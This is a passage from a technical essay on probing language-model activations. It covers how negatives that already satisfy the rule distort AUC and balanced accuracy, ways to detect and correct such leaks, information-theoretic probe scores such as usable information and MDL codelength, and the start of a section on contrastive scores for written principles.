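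Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a more general rebound. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts that said "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. X was most likely soon after the instruction, especially when the text in between was about the same topic. One of the larger models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound. However, the rebound curves compare X's probability with its probability after the longest texts, not with its probability after a prompt that lacks the instruction. Language models often repeat recent words, so X might have been just as likely after "do mention X". Either way, the prompt makes X more likely, so the cause matters little when choosing negatives.

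### What the leak rate does to a score

The effects are easy to calculate if the leaky negatives are distributed like the positives. Shuffled brackets satisfy this condition exactly if the positives are drawn at random from the 14 balanced strings, because shuffling produces each of the 14 equally often.

Take balanced accuracy first. A perfect probe labels all the positives and all the true negatives correctly. It also labels the leaky negatives as positive, which counts as an error, so its accuracy on the nominal negatives is 1 − a. Its balanced accuracy is

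[1 + (1 − a)] / 2 = 1 − a/2.

With shuffled strings, this gives 90%, while the counting probe gets 50%. But the counting probe had a balanced accuracy of 88.4% on clean but easy negatives, so a reader who saw the 90% and the 88.4% in different papers might think the two probes were about equally good.

For the AUC, draw one positive and one nominal negative at random. With probability 1 − a, the negative is real, and the positive scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability a, both items are really positives from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score higher. Therefore

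observed AUC = (1 − a) × true AUC + a/2.

At a leak rate of 20%, a true AUC of 0.95 becomes 0.86, and even a perfect probe can't exceed 0.90.

For a difference of means, let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the positives and the true negatives. The average of the nominal negatives is aμ₊ + (1 − a)μ₋, and subtracting it from μ₊ leaves

(1 − a)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The vector has the same direction but is shorter, which could mislead anyone who compares its length across models. If larger models follow the instruction "answer carelessly" more reliably, their negatives satisfy the rule less, so the vector gets longer with model size even if the models represent the rule equally well.

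*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version in which the positives may be contaminated too. If a share b of the positives are really negatives, the observed AUC is (1 − a − b) times the true AUC, plus (a + b)/2. Balanced accuracy follows the same formula. As long as a + b is less than 1, whichever of two probes scores higher on the true labels also scores higher on the nominal labels, apart from sampling error. The paper gives evidence that AUC and balanced accuracy are essentially the only measures for which this holds whatever the amount of contamination.

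Leaks seem to do less damage in training data than in test data. Elkan and Noto trained one classifier on the true labels of their protein records and another that treated all 4,906 random records as negatives, although 348 of them were positives. When tested on the true labels, the first classifier had an AUC of 0.9912 and the second 0.9895. If the 348 hidden positives resembled the other positives, the second classifier's AUC would have been about 0.955 when scored on the nominal labels. Menon and colleagues had similar results with a collection of spam emails. When they mislabelled 10% of the positives in the training data and tested on correct labels, the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.973.

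Leaky training data can still make a probe's usual threshold unsuitable. Suppose there are ten shuffled strings for every balanced one, and on average two of the ten are also balanced. Then only a third of all the balanced strings in the data have a positive label. The best possible probe would give balanced strings a probability of 1/3 and unbalanced ones a probability of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, it would classify every string as unbalanced, despite ranking them perfectly.

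Elkan and Noto divide the classifier's probabilities by c, the share of true positives that are labelled positive (here 1/3). They estimate c from the classifier's average output on held-out labelled positives. Menon and colleagues show that a researcher doesn't need to know c to maximize balanced accuracy, because the best threshold is the share of positive labels in the data, here 1/11.

### When the leaks are unlike the positives

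Elkan and Noto call their assumption "selected completely at random", meaning that every true positive is equally likely to be labeled positive. This assumption often fails. For example, a model told to answer carelessly might still answer easy questions carefully, and the negatives that satisfy the rule would then be mostly easy questions.

If the leaky negatives have an average activation μ_L, the difference of means becomes

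(1 − a)(μ₊ − μ₋) + a(μ₊ − μ_L).

Both groups in the second term satisfy the rule, so the term contains only the other ways in which the labelled positives differ from the leaks, such as question difficulty. It rotates the direction towards those differences. Suppose that this second difference is perpendicular to the first and four times as long, which is possible if difficulty affects the activations more than the rule does. A leak rate of 20% then rotates the direction by 45 degrees.

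The AUC formula also changes, with a/2 replaced by a times the probability that a positive outscores a leaky negative. That probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so at a leak rate of 20%, a true AUC of 0.95 could be measured as anything from 0.76 to 0.96.

Exchanging the halves of 14 balanced strings shows how misleading it can be when negatives already satisfy the rule. Ten of the strings become unbalanced, but the other four stay balanced because each half is balanced on its own, as in `(())()()`. The table gives AUCs for a probe for balance and for one that only subtracts the number of closing brackets in the first half from the number of opening ones. The positives are the 14 balanced strings.

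| Probe | All 14 exchanged strings | The 10 that are unbalanced | All 56 unbalanced strings with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference at the halfway point | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

On the leaky labels, the wrong probe beats the right one because the leaks are not distributed like the positives. If they were, the probes would stay in the same order. Every leaky string has a halfway difference of exactly zero, while most positives have a higher one, so the halfway probe ranks most positives above the leaks. The balance probe gives the positives and the leaks the same score. A difference of means would also shift toward the halfway difference, because the leaks reduce the average difference in balance by 29% but the one at the halfway point by only 17%.

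Removing the four leaky strings brings the two probes level but doesn't separate them. That takes negatives made in some other way.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers the general case, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. When it does, no single leak rate can correct every probe's score.

### Finding and removing leaks

If code can check the rule, a researcher can use it to reject negatives that satisfy the rule. For brackets, the code adds one to a running count for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. The string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. The researcher can reshuffle each string until it fails this check, which picks at random from the 56 matched negatives and ensures that no balanced string is used as a negative. Similar checks exist for arithmetic, output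 formats and programs that come with tests.

Code can't determine whether the model checked the facts in an answer, so people have to read a sample. They should read positives and negatives in mixed order, without seeing the labels, the prompts or the probe's scores, because someone who knows that an answer is supposed to be careless will see carelessness more easily. If annotators find no leaks among 100 randomly chosen negatives, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is still about 3%.

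Language models can do some of this work under the same conditions. When Rana selected the one-word prompts, a language model answered each question without seeing the intended answer. A prompt stayed in the dataset only if the model's answer matched the intended one.

When negatives come from prompts, the researcher should also check whether the model broke the rule. One answer per prompt may not be enough, since a model that breaks the rule once may follow it the next time. Rana drew 16 answers for each prompt. If the model follows the rule despite the negative prompt, dropping the whole pair is better than dropping only the negative. Otherwise the questions where the model followed the rule anyway would appear only among the positives, and the probe could use their difficulty as a cue.

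Checking outputs doesn't detect every leak. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that mentioned the forbidden concept, and their probes still detected it in the activations. A probe of what the model represents needs a prompt that leaves the concept out.

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) combine several checks in an automatic filter. They build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations, to change its output from one word to a related one. GPT-4o writes pairs of clue lists for "treasury" and "bank", such as "money, finance, bonds, reserve" and "money, finance, teller, account". The prompt forbids both target words and their simple variants, but one list for "bank" contained "bank", and one for "teacher" contained "teaching".

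The filter has four stages:

1. Code removes pairs that contain either word, a variant or a near-synonym, as well as pairs with vague clues such as "thing" or lists of very different lengths.
2. GPT-4o checks each remaining pair for leaks, balance and fit, and three separate runs must all approve it.
3. A probe on the model's activations has to separate the positive lists from the negative ones with an AUC of at least 0.70.
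4. Code removes near-duplicates.

About 130 of every 500 pairs remain after filtering. The first stage removes roughly 18%, mostly because of leaks and vague clues. On a scale from 0 to 2, the finished vectors scored 1.28 for moving the output to the intended word, compared with 1.18 without the first stage and 1.11 without the second. In the second stage, GPT-4o sees which word each list is supposed to suggest, so the check is not blind. GPT-4o also wrote the lists, so it may overlook its own mistakes.

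### Correcting the score

When researchers can't remove the leaks but know how common they are, they can correct the score. Rearranging the AUC formula gives

true AUC = (observed AUC − a/2) / (1 − a).

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) derives corrections of this kind for the AUC, the full ROC curve and the precision-recall curve. The false-positive rate also needs correcting, because some apparent false positives are negatives that satisfy the rule. If a is the share of such negatives and the probe detects a share t of the true positives, the true false-positive rate is (observed rate − a × t)/(1 − a). For a perfect probe on shuffled strings, this gives (0.2 − 0.2 × 1)/0.8 = 0.

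The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the leak rate, a. Suppose a probe has an observed AUC of 0.86, and annotators find 20 leaks among 100 negatives. The corrected AUC is 0.95. But the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate runs from about 13% to 29%, so the corrected AUC could be anywhere from 0.92 to 1.01, even though an AUC can't exceed 1. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* also produced some estimates above 1 and lowered them to 1.

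Menon and colleagues show how to estimate the leak rate without annotation. Some items with negative labels are just like the positives, so even an ideal classifier can't assign a positive label with certainty. When there are equal numbers of positive and negative labels, its highest output is 1/(1 + a), where a is the leak rate. A maximum of 0.83 therefore implies a leak rate of about 20%.

This method works poorly for most probes. Menon and colleagues warn that it needs a flexible classifier, since a linear one can produce outputs close to 1 whatever the leak rate. It also assumes that some items are unmistakably positive. If the network represents the rule only vaguely, the outputs will stay low even with perfect labels, and the method will wrongly attribute this to negatives that satisfy the rule. The corrected score would then be too high, especially for the networks that represent the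 rule worst.

### Why the probe can't filter its own test

A negative that a probe scores highly may already satisfy the rule, but the high score may equally be a mistake by the probe. Deleting all the high-scoring negatives would delete these mistakes too, which would improve any probe's score.

A useless probe that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the negatives raises its AUC to 0.6, and deleting the highest-scoring share d raises it to (1 + d)/2. If 20% of the negatives are leaks, deleting the highest-scoring fifth raises a perfect probe's AUC from 0.9 to 1.0. Both AUCs rise by 0.1, so the size of the improvement doesn't show whether the deleted items were leaks.

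The counting probe gains even more. Suppose the negatives are all 256 strings, including the 14 balanced ones, and the researcher deletes every negative that the probe calls balanced. This removes the 14 balanced strings, but also the 56 that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Those 56 are the only negatives that could show that the probe ignores order, so it gets a perfect score on the remaining 186.

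The third stage of *AutoLexSteer* carries this risk because it keeps only pairs that a probe can separate. This is reasonable for building steering vectors, and removing the stage lowered the steering score from 1.28 to 0.84, a larger drop than removing any other stage caused. But it would be circular to cite a probe's high AUC on the remaining pairs as evidence that the model represents the difference between the two words.

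A probe's scores can still help annotators find leaks, provided that the annotators judge each negative by the rule and don't see its score. They also need to check a random sample of the low-scoring negatives. If they check only the high-scoring ones, the low-scoring leaks will stay in the set, and each will count as a correct answer for the probe.

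## What does a probe score in bits measure?

A perfect probe for balance scores 90% balanced accuracy when tested on shuffled strings, and a counting probe scores 88.4% when tested on all the unbalanced strings, so the metric barely distinguishes them. Some researchers instead report scores in bits, which have a firmer basis in information theory. But several different quantities are measured in bits, so a reader has to know which one a study reports.

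### Entropy and mutual information

One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before anyone looks at it. More generally, the entropy of a label Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since its result is easier to guess. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty from learning something else. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room, and a friend reports the result correctly nine times out of ten. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the mutual information is

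I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

In probing, Y is the label and X is the activations. Nobody knows the true probability of each label given the activations, so researchers use the probe's probabilities. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of q, its loss is log₂(1/q) bits. The average loss is the cross-entropy, and subtracting it from H(Y) gives an estimate of the mutual information. Wrong probabilities can only raise the average loss, so only sampling error can make the estimate too high.

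Unlike accuracy, a score in bits depends on whether the probe's confidence is justified. A listener who trusts the friend's report 99% guesses the coin correctly as often as one who trusts it 90%. But the overconfident listener's average loss is 0.68 bits per toss instead of 0.47, which lowers the estimate from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

### Does a perfect probe measure the network at all?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should estimate mutual information, then showed that this has an awkward consequence. Their argument has four steps:

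1. To ask how much the activations encode about a property is to ask for the mutual information between the activations and the label.
2. The activations are a function of the input. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no function of the input can carry more information about the label than the input does.
3. Different inputs almost certainly produce different activations, because the activations are vectors of real numbers and an exact coincidence is very unlikely. In principle, someone could therefore work out the input from the activations, so they can't carry less information than the input either.
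4. The activations and the input therefore carry exactly the same amount of information about the label.

If all 256 strings of eight brackets are equally likely, the entropy of "balanced or not" is 0.31 bits, and seeing the string removes all of it. If a network gives each string its own vector, the mutual information between those vectors and balance is therefore also 0.31 bits, whether the network has random weights or recognises balanced strings perfectly. A probe with no restrictions would measure this property of the strings and could not distinguish the two networks.

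Since every probe underestimates the mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex, instead of following the usual advice to prefer simple ones. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a probe finding structure in the activations. They also object to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks because these penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

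The second and third steps are hard to dispute, except that computer arithmetic has limited precision. The first step is weak, as Pimentel and colleagues partly concede. They accept that a network might make information easier to extract without adding any, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

### Control functions

Instead of changing the labels, Pimentel and colleagues compare the activations with a degraded version of them. A control function c removes some of the information in the activations R, and the gain is what the full activations offer beyond the rest:

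gain = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)).

Their control functions removed the context by replacing each word's activations with a vector that depends only on the word. They tested multilingual BERT on parts of speech in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the one that performed best on validation data. The table gives results in bits for three of the languages. The control is fastText, a set of context-free word vectors.

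| Language | Entropy of the tags | Left after seeing BERT's activations | Left after seeing fastText vectors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it was positive in all eleven but never exceeded 12% of the entropy. In English, then, the words already contained nearly all the information about parts of speech.

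A negative gain should be impossible, because the word can be computed from BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues explain that with limited data, their probes could not learn to recover it well enough. Even probes chosen to be powerful therefore fell well short of perfect, and their scores depended partly on how easy the activations were to read. In practice, no probe reaches the limit that the argument about perfect probes describes.

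Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's cross-entropy into three terms:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL.

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of bits added by errors in the probe's probabilities. For the overconfident listener, the cross-entropy is 1 − 0.53 + 0.21 = 0.68 bits. A low cross-entropy can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned to use them well. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that this distinction is valid after all.

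If the data-processing argument holds, the first two terms of the formula are the same for a trained network and a random one. Any difference between their cross-entropies must then come from the third term, so the disagreement is about how to interpret that term. Pimentel and colleagues treat it as estimation error, but it would also contain everything the comparison reveals about training.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks, which randomise the labels, are equivalent to control functions, which randomise the activations. When both use cross-entropy, each has an error equal to the difference between two KL terms. With ideal randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

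The proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This holds when labels are shuffled across individual occurrences of words, but Hewitt and Liang gave each word one fixed random tag, so activations that identify the word also carry information about its tag. The proof also assumes that the control function's output contains no information about the label, but Pimentel and colleagues' control functions preserved the word's identity, which can help predict the label.

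The experiments also give little support for the equivalence. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single type of control gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are low, so a researcher can't count on the two criteria to lead to the same probe.

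### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that escapes the data-processing argument. It asks how much a stated family of probes, V, can learn from the activations. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average payment that any probe f in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

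H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes that ignore the activations. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The family V must include probes that ignore their input, so the score is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Computation can create usable information, though it can't create mutual information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its decrypted version are equally informative to a reader with unlimited computing power, but a reader who can't break the code learns something only from the decrypted version.

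Suppose half the examples are balanced bracket strings and half are drawn from all 242 unbalanced ones. Let d be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe gets 0 bits of usable information about the label from d, just as it got an AUC of only 0.5. If the network's next layer computes whether d is zero, a linear probe can get 0.57 bits from that signal. The mutual information with the label is 0.57 bits in both cases, so the layer increases usable information but not mutual information.

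Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* makes the same point with imaginary boxes that process hard logic problems. One box gives each problem a unique serial number, which preserves all the mutual information with the solution but doesn't help anyone find it. Another prints the solution in an unknown code of two nonsense words, which an observer can soon decipher. Hewitt's principle is that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict", whether or not the system uses it.

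The score depends on the choice of V, the family of probes allowed. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. The statement "the activations contain 0.57 usable bits" is therefore incomplete without "for a linear probe". Researchers still don't agree on the best family, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the preference for simple probes as disputed.

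A low probe score does not show that the activations lack information about the label. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can have high mutual information with a label but little usable information about it, if they encode the label in a highly nonlinear form. The network may still be able to use that encoding. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the model's output even though three decoders, including a two-layer probe, could not recover the answer.

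Unlike accuracy, usable information is defined for an explicit probe family and is higher when the probe's confidence is justified. It is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple families, the likely error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of examples. But usable information doesn't distinguish the rule from a cue, and showing that training produced the information requires a comparison with random networks.

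### What do the activations add to a baseline?

When researchers know of a cue, they often probe it separately and subtract its score from the score for the activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that detect which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were between 11.7 and 22.9 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that used only the words. This is good evidence that the probes don't simply repeat what the classifier does, but the difference doesn't measure how much the activations add to the words.

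Hewitt shows how subtracting a baseline's accuracy can mislead, using a sentence in which "record" occurs both as a noun and as a verb. A probe given only the words labels the part of speech correctly for 75% of them. If a model's activations encoded only the parts of speech that the words alone don't determine, a probe on those activations would get 25%. Subtracting the baseline would then give −50 points, even though the activations contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

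Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline B to both probes:

score([B; activations]) − score([B; 0]).

One probe receives the baseline and the activations, and the other receives the baseline and a row of zeros. In the example, the first probe tags every word correctly, so its accuracy is 25 points higher than the second's. If the score is negative cross-entropy instead of accuracy, the difference between the two scores estimates the usable information that the activations add to the baseline.

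Hewitt and colleagues used this method to revisit whether ELMo's first or second layer better represents parts of speech. Probes had been more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. The table gives the information, in bits, that linear probes can use, with ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline.

| Property | Subtraction: first layer | Subtraction: second layer | Conditional: first layer | Conditional: second layer |
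|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The first layer still scores better than the second on parts of speech, but its lead is half as large. The second layer apparently loses some information that the word vectors already had, but keeps most of what came from context. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its word vectors, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

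Conditional probing suits the bracket task well. With all 242 unbalanced strings as negatives and the two classes weighted equally, knowing whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets removes 0.57 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is balanced. If the baseline already includes this information, activations that encode only equal numbers add nothing, and activations that encode balance add the other 0.43 bits.

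But the baseline has to be in a form that the probe family can use. If a researcher gives a linear probe the raw difference d as the baseline, the probe can't use it. Activations that encode only whether the numbers are equal then get credit for 0.57 bits, and the researcher may think that counting has been ruled out. The researcher can catch this by checking that the baseline alone scores as high as the cue should allow.

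### Charging for the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe lets her use fewer bits for the labels, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to convey it are counted too. The total number of bits is the codelength.

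In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first block of labels without compression, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K classes. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the codelength is

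L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 80 labels of two kinds, in blocks that end at labels 10, 20, 40 and 80. The probe learns quickly on network A and slowly on network B. To keep the table simple, we assume that the probe gives every correct label within a block the same probability.

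| Labels sent | Network A: probability | Network A: bits | Network B: probability | Network B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | uncompressed | 10.0 | uncompressed | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 19.2 | | 37.7 |

The two probes do equally well in the last block, but B's code is almost twice as long because its probe needed more examples. Sending the labels uncompressed would take 80 bits, so the compression is 80/19.2 = 4.2 for A and 2.1 for B.

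Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. Weights that need less precision take fewer bits to send, so training favours a small, simple probe. The two codes gave similar results in their experiments.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using about 950,000 labels and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in percent and online codelength in thousands of bits.

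| Activations | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Codelength: real tags | Codelength: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with the random tags than with the real ones, yet the random tags needed a code 1.7 times as long. On the model's first layer, accuracy differed by less than 6 points, but the code for the random tags was more than five times as long. For that layer, the variational code, which removes unneeded units, left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers with the real tags, and 272 and 260 with the random ones.

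Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. In eight, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's first and second layers also changed with the probe's random starting values, while the codelength ranking did not.

These results show that codelength is a good way to detect a probe that memorises, but they don't show which layer is better. The first layer has the shorter code for the real tags, but the second has the larger gap in codelength between real and random tags, just as the first has higher accuracy and the second has higher selectivity.

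### Do random networks have longer codes?

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. For part-of-speech labels in a larger dataset, the online codelength was 462,000 bits for the word vectors, 294,000 for the random first layer and 192,000 for the trained first layer.

They conclude that a random network benefits from context less than half as much as a trained one. This holds for compression, which rises from 24.5 to 38.5 with random layers and to 58.8 with trained ones. But measured in bits, the random layers save 168,000 and the trained layers 270,000, so the random layers save 62% as much. The two measures differ because compression is a ratio, and saving the same number of bits raises it more when the code is already short. The result for sentence structure is much clearer, because the random layer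 saves only 68,000 of 579,000 bits.

A short code alone therefore doesn't show that training put the information in the model. Researchers still need to compare the codelength with that of random networks, and they should report the savings in bits as well as the compression.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) offers an argument that would make this comparison unnecessary. It treats a probe as having a capacity of P bits. It claims that if the model's parameters contain no knowledge of N balanced labels, the probe's accuracy on its training data can exceed 50% by at most an amount proportional to √(P/N). High accuracy on a large dataset would then prove that the model has the knowledge.

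This is a sound limit on how many arbitrary labels a probe can memorise, but the labels in most probing studies depend on the input, and even a random network passes on much of the input. A probe that reads only whether the first bracket is an opening one needs very few bits of capacity, yet it has a balanced accuracy of 76% against all the unbalanced strings, and this doesn't fall as the dataset grows.

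### How researchers have used codelength since

Recent studies usually choose codelength because they distrust accuracy. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which probes for features of speech sounds, reports compression instead of accuracy because a probe can do well even with random labels or an untrained network. Dividing codelength by the length of the uncompressed code also makes scores comparable across datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) argues that traditional probes' results depend too much on how researchers configure them.

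*PolyPythias* (2025) followed probes through fifty training runs of small language models and divided the codelength for real labels by the codelength for random ones. On tasks about meaning, such as sentiment, this ratio ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower in models with more than 100 million parameters than in smaller ones, so the larger models compressed the real labels better. On grammatical tasks, size made little difference. Random labels don't control for cues in the wording, which matter a lot for sentiment. Comparing checkpoints within a run at least shows how much changed during training.

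*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model of time series, replaces the true labels with random ones, on the assumption that a selective probe cannot compress them. This control has the same weakness as measuring accuracy on shuffled labels. Alice encodes each label before the probe trains on it, so no probe can compress independent random labels on average, and passing the control is no evidence that a probe is selective. Hewitt and Liang's random tags for words do test selectivity, since Voita and Titov's probe compressed them almost tenfold on the first layer.

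Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) report both codelength and mutual information in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They tested methods that highlight the words a model supposedly relied on. For each method, they used the five highest importance scores to predict whether the model had answered from the given text or from memory. They divided the mutual information by the entropy of the labels to get the share of uncertainty removed. When the text contradicted the model's memory, the method that deletes words one at a time typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty, while two widely used methods removed about 9%.

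Sun and colleagues added codelength because mutual information doesn't penalize complexity and is prone to overfitting. The two scores showed similar trends, so overfitting is less likely to explain the differences between methods.

### Which probe read the rule?

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists several criticisms of accuracy that have led researchers to information theory. Accuracy depends on the probe's capacity and the amount of data, and it can be high because of superficial cues. Codelength and usable information address the dependence on capacity and data, but the brackets show that they don't address the problem of superficial cues.

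Take equal numbers of positives and negatives, so that the labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and a probe that answers yes for every positive. Let f be the share of negatives for which it also answers yes. It then says yes to (1 + f)/2 of all the strings, and 1/(1 + f) of those are positives. When it says no, there is no uncertainty left. The mutual information between its answer and the label is

1 − [(1 + f)/2] × h(1/(1 + f)),

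where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

The counting probe returns yes for 56 of the 242 unbalanced strings, so f = 0.23 and the score is 1 − 0.616 × 0.697 = 0.57 bits. A perfect probe for balance, tested on shuffled strings, returns yes for the 20% that are balanced (the leaks), so f = 0.20 and the score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.650 = 0.61 bits.

| What the probe reads | Negatives | Balanced accuracy | Bits |
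|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 186 strings with unequal numbers | 100% | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers | All 242 unbalanced strings | 88.4% | 0.57 |
| Equal numbers | 56 strings with equal numbers, wrongly ordered | 50% | 0.00 |
| Balance | Any of the above | 100% | 1.00 |
| Balance | Shuffled strings, 20% leaky | 90% | 0.61 |
| Balance | One opening and one closing bracket swapped, 42% leaky | 79% | 0.38 |

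The formula contains only f, so the score doesn't distinguish a probe that accepts a negative because it ignores the rule from one that accepts it because the label is wrong. At a leak rate of 23.1%, the perfect probe and the counting probe would get the same score. At 42%, the perfect probe scores well below the counting probe's 0.57 bits.

Codelength has the same problem. Even after the probes have finished learning, Alice needs 0.39 bits per label with the perfect probe on shuffled strings and 0.43 with the counting probe on all unbalanced ones. Over 1,000 labels, the difference is about 40 bits. If balance takes more than 40 extra bits to learn compared with counting, which is plausible for a more complicated rule, the counting probe has the shorter code.

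Scores in bits also depend on the mix of classes. If all 256 strings are equally likely, a perfect probe scores 0.31 bits and the counting probe 0.11. If one paper reported 0.31 bits for a perfect probe and another reported 0.57 for a counting probe, a reader comparing the two scores would wrongly rank the counting probe higher. Dividing by the entropy of the labels, as Sun and colleagues do, gives the perfect probe 100% and the counting probe 35%.

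Bits have the advantage that a researcher can calculate them for each example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this pointwise version of usable information, which is the logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct label minus the logarithm of the probability it would give that label without seeing the input. The value can be negative for a single example, although the average can't be negative for the best probe in the family.

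With the perfect probe on shuffled strings, each positive contributes +0.74 bits, each true negative +1 and each leak −1.58. With the counting probe on all unbalanced strings, each positive contributes +0.70 bits, each negative with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets +1 and each wrongly ordered negative −1.41. The two averages are similar, and neither shows that one group of negatives scores far below zero. Reading a few of those negatives distinguishes the two cases. The labels are wrong if the strings are balanced, like `(()())()`, and the probe is wrong if they are unbalanced, like `())(()()`.

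## Can a contrastive score show that a model has taken in a written principle?

A contrastive score takes a text that goes with one principle and tests whether that principle can be identified among a list of alternatives from the model's own probabilities. It doesn't need a label for whether each text follows the principle. Such labels are easy to assign when the rule is that brackets must balance, but much harder when it is a broadcaster's rule on impartiality. The alternative principles are the negatives, so the score depends heavily on where they come from.

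### Picking the true principle from a list

The standard contrastive score, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who trained networks to recognise the true continuation of a recording or an image among randomly chosen pieces of data. To apply it to principles, let s₀ measure how well a text fits its true principle, and let s₁ to s_K measure how well it fits K alternatives. With a language model, s is usually the log of the probability that the model gives the text after reading the principle. The score is

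log(K + 1) + log{exp(s₀) / [exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)]}.

With natural logarithms, the score is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a text has probability 0.008 after its true principle and 0.001 after each of two alternatives. The true principle's share of the total is 0.8, so the score is log 3 + log 0.8 = 0.88 nats. If all three probabilities were equal, the score would be zero. The share can't exceed 1, so with K alternatives the score can't exceed log(K + 1), which is 1.10 nats when K is 2.

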